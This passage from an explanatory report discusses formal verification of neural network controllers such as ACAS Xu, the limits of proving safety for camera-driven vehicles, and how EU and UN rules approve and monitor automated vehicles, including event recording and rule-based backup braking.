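| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |

Across all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left five checks unfinished. The finished checks took about ten days of computing. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its proofs are guaranteed to be correct.

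The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining the network.

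In both cases a person had to decide what the counterexample meant. For ACAS Xu, the table helps because it contains an answer for each situation, but a network that drives a car has no such table.

### What current tools can prove

Verification tools have become much faster, and an annual competition compares them on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools, three of which settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each check had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set took at most six hours. In both years, the best tools used graphics chips to calculate bounds on each unit's output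 and split the problem when the bounds were too loose.

The tools can also handle some small flight controllers. Two tools settled all 80 checks on a controller for a simplified quadrotor. The checks tested a form of stability, roughly that the controller keeps bringing the drone back toward its target state. The problem included a model of how the drone moves, so these proofs concern flight over time and not just a single output.

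Image networks are harder to check. In one set of 200 checks on networks that classify small photos, the best tool settled 160, though the set left out the easiest cases. On 60 checks chosen partly for their difficulty, it settled 38.

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its performance, as can making it readable. One group in the competition trained image classifiers to give the same answer despite small changes in brightness. One trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the full brightness range classified 84 per cent of test photos correctly, and the winning tool could prove the answer correct and stable for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

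Verifiers can contain bugs too. The competition's organizers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-place tool. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why camera properties are hard to state

The main problem for camera-driven vehicles is writing down what to prove, and faster tools don't solve it. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities on named inputs. For a camera, an engineer would need a formula that picks out every possible image with a pedestrian in the lane, whatever the clothes, weather or light, and finding that formula would mean solving pedestrian detection.

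Most image properties therefore start from a particular picture and allow only small changes to it. One set of checks in the 2026 competition tests road-sign classifiers on nine images, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel. A proof would show that changes this small can't alter how a classifier labels those nine images, but it would not cover a sign with a sticker on it or a sign in any other image.

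Another set of checks, from indoor robotics, tests whether a network still recognizes an object when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 checks, but the movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers in 10 microseconds.

Researchers can cover larger changes by having a second network generate the images. The verifier then proves that the classifier is right for every image the generator can produce within set limits. Six tools settled all 72 checks of this kind on slanted handwritten digits. For a car, such a proof would cover only the scenes the generator can produce, so it would not cover a pedestrian pushing a bicycle if the generator never produced one.

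A safety proof for an ACAS Xu network doesn't require anyone to understand the units inside it, but the proof depends on inputs and outputs with known meanings. This weakens the claim that safety doesn't need readability. In a car, such inputs could come from a perception module's object list or a concept layer, and the proof would then assume that the labels are right. Proofs about decision trees that receive positions and speeds make the same assumption.

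### How Europe approves a vehicle it can't inspect fully

European regulators rely mainly on testing and supervision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles. An authority must grant this approval before a manufacturer can sell a model. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), but the provisions below are from the original text.

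The manufacturer first declares the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it can drive. These may include the area, road types, weather, light and time of day. The vehicle must recognize when it reaches the limits of this domain and bring itself to a safe stop.

The authority then tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. The required scenarios include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and another vehicle cutting in. Simulation can add to these tests but can't replace them. Some requirements are as exact as the ACAS Xu properties. For most vehicles, the system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if

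time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the vehicle takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A test can show whether a vehicle meets the requirement at the speeds and distances tried, but the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle also meets it at others.

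Auditors also check how the manufacturer manages safety, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a human-driven one. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Testing before sale could hardly show that a vehicle meets this limit. By a standard statistical rule, 95 per cent confidence would require about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles.

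Supervision therefore continues after approval. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of collisions that cause an injury needing medical assistance, significant damage or an airbag deployment. They must also report certain other safety problems within a month and the system's performance on the road every year.

### Recording a reason and explaining a decision

The 2022 text doesn't require a manufacturer to explain individual driving decisions. The closest provision requires the vehicle to record 17 kinds of event, including a collision, the start of emergency operation, a system failure and an abandoned lane change. Each record contains the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

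"Obstacle ahead" might satisfy that phrase, and the provision doesn't require the recorded reason to be faithful. The list also omits ordinary decisions, such as continuing through a junction. If a car failed to respond to a pedestrian, the required record might contain only the collision, without the sequence of classifications and predicted paths that allowed investigators to reconstruct the Tempe crash.

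The regulation does require the manufacturer to explain the system as a whole by listing every input, describing how each one affects the system's behaviour, and outlining how the system makes decisions. This could be informative for a modular system, but for an end-to-end model the input might be "front camera image" and the description "affects steering and speed". An authority would learn almost nothing from that.

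Eriksson analyses the regulation as a response to opacity, building on three forms described by the researcher Jenna Burrell. These come from deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the mismatch between how trained models compute and how people reason. Eriksson adds a fourth, which comes from behaviour that emerges on the open road.

The regulation's provisions fit these forms fairly well. Inspectors can see confidential material at the manufacturer's premises, which addresses secrecy, and assessors must have specified qualifications, which addresses training. Neither measure makes a network's computations understandable. As Eriksson points out, the scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves, not how its parts work. Limits on where the vehicle may drive reduce the variety of situations it meets, and monitoring on public roads is meant to catch what the tests missed.

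Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, because regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles are on the market, making the public subjects in a continuing experiment. That seems fair, although some faults in new drugs and aircraft also appear only in use. The comparison fits pedestrians less well because they never chose to take part.

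### The UN regulation of June 2026

The United Nations has since adopted a similar approach. On June 24, 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN Regulation as number 185, covering vehicles that include cars, buses and trucks.

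Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organizations, called the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

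The draft Global Technical Regulation required vehicles to have a system that stores safety-relevant data about automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The final edits to the UN Regulation in June changed its data-recording specifications. These accounts don't settle whether the adopted rules also require an explanation of individual decisions. A duty to store data is weaker than a duty to explain decisions, since a manufacturer could store a network's inputs and outputs without being able to explain how the network got from one to the other.

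### Situations that nobody listed

Proofs and tests cover only what someone thought to specify, and this limitation is the best argument for interpretability. The European regulation repeatedly refers to "reasonably foreseeable" situations. It also requires manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, which implies that the original list will be incomplete.

Looking inside a network can reveal a problem that the tests weren't designed to catch. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard discovered that iPad ignored its rear camera. Once engineers know about such a problem, they can write a test for it.

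A test can also end safely even when the planner is faulty. In Motional's cyclist test, the backup system's braking would have satisfied any check for collisions alone, but a low concept value made the safety driver suspicious.

Supporters of testing can reasonably reply that an engineer could have found the same fault without a concept layer, by switching off the backup system in a simulator. But someone would have had to think of that test, and the car's perfect record gave them little reason to. Interpretability can miss faults too, since a concept layer can't reveal a hazard that its concepts don't cover. No one has shown that any of these methods finds more faults per hour of engineering time than additional testing would.

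### Rule-based backup systems

A simple backup system that can override the network provides many of the practical benefits of both approaches. The European regulation lists a separate redundant system as one possible safety measure. If a manufacturer uses one to take over after a fault, it must explain how the switchover works and what the backup can and can't do.

A minimal backup might brake for a stationary obstacle when

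gap ≤ v² / (2 × 6) + 0.25 × v

The first term is the braking distance at 6 m/s², and the second allows for the delay before full braking. At 50 km/h, the car would start to brake about 20 metres from the obstacle. An engineer can prove that the car will stop in time if the measured gap is correct and the brakes work as assumed. An investigator can also read the rule and see why the car braked. The proof doesn't depend on what the network does, so the network can remain opaque.

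The rule still depends on measuring the gap correctly. If the backup uses the same perception network as the planner, neither will respond to a pedestrian the network misses. Separate sensors or a different detection method would reduce this risk, and the regulation lists these as options but doesn't require them. Braking can also be unsafe, for example on a motorway with a truck close behind. The approval tests must check that a vehicle doesn't block traffic by stopping too often.

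A backup can also hide the planner's faults, as it did in the cyclist test. The required record might accurately show that emergency braking began because of a cyclist, but not that the planner had intended to continue. Engineers could easily fix this by saving the planner's intended trajectory whenever the backup intervenes and treating each intervention as a possible planner fault. The 2022 regulation doesn't list the intended trajectory among the data a vehicle must record.

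Designers must also decide how early the backup should act. Braking early means that false detections cause hard stops that traffic behind may not expect, but waiting for more certainty, as Uber's system did in Tempe, can leave too little room to stop.
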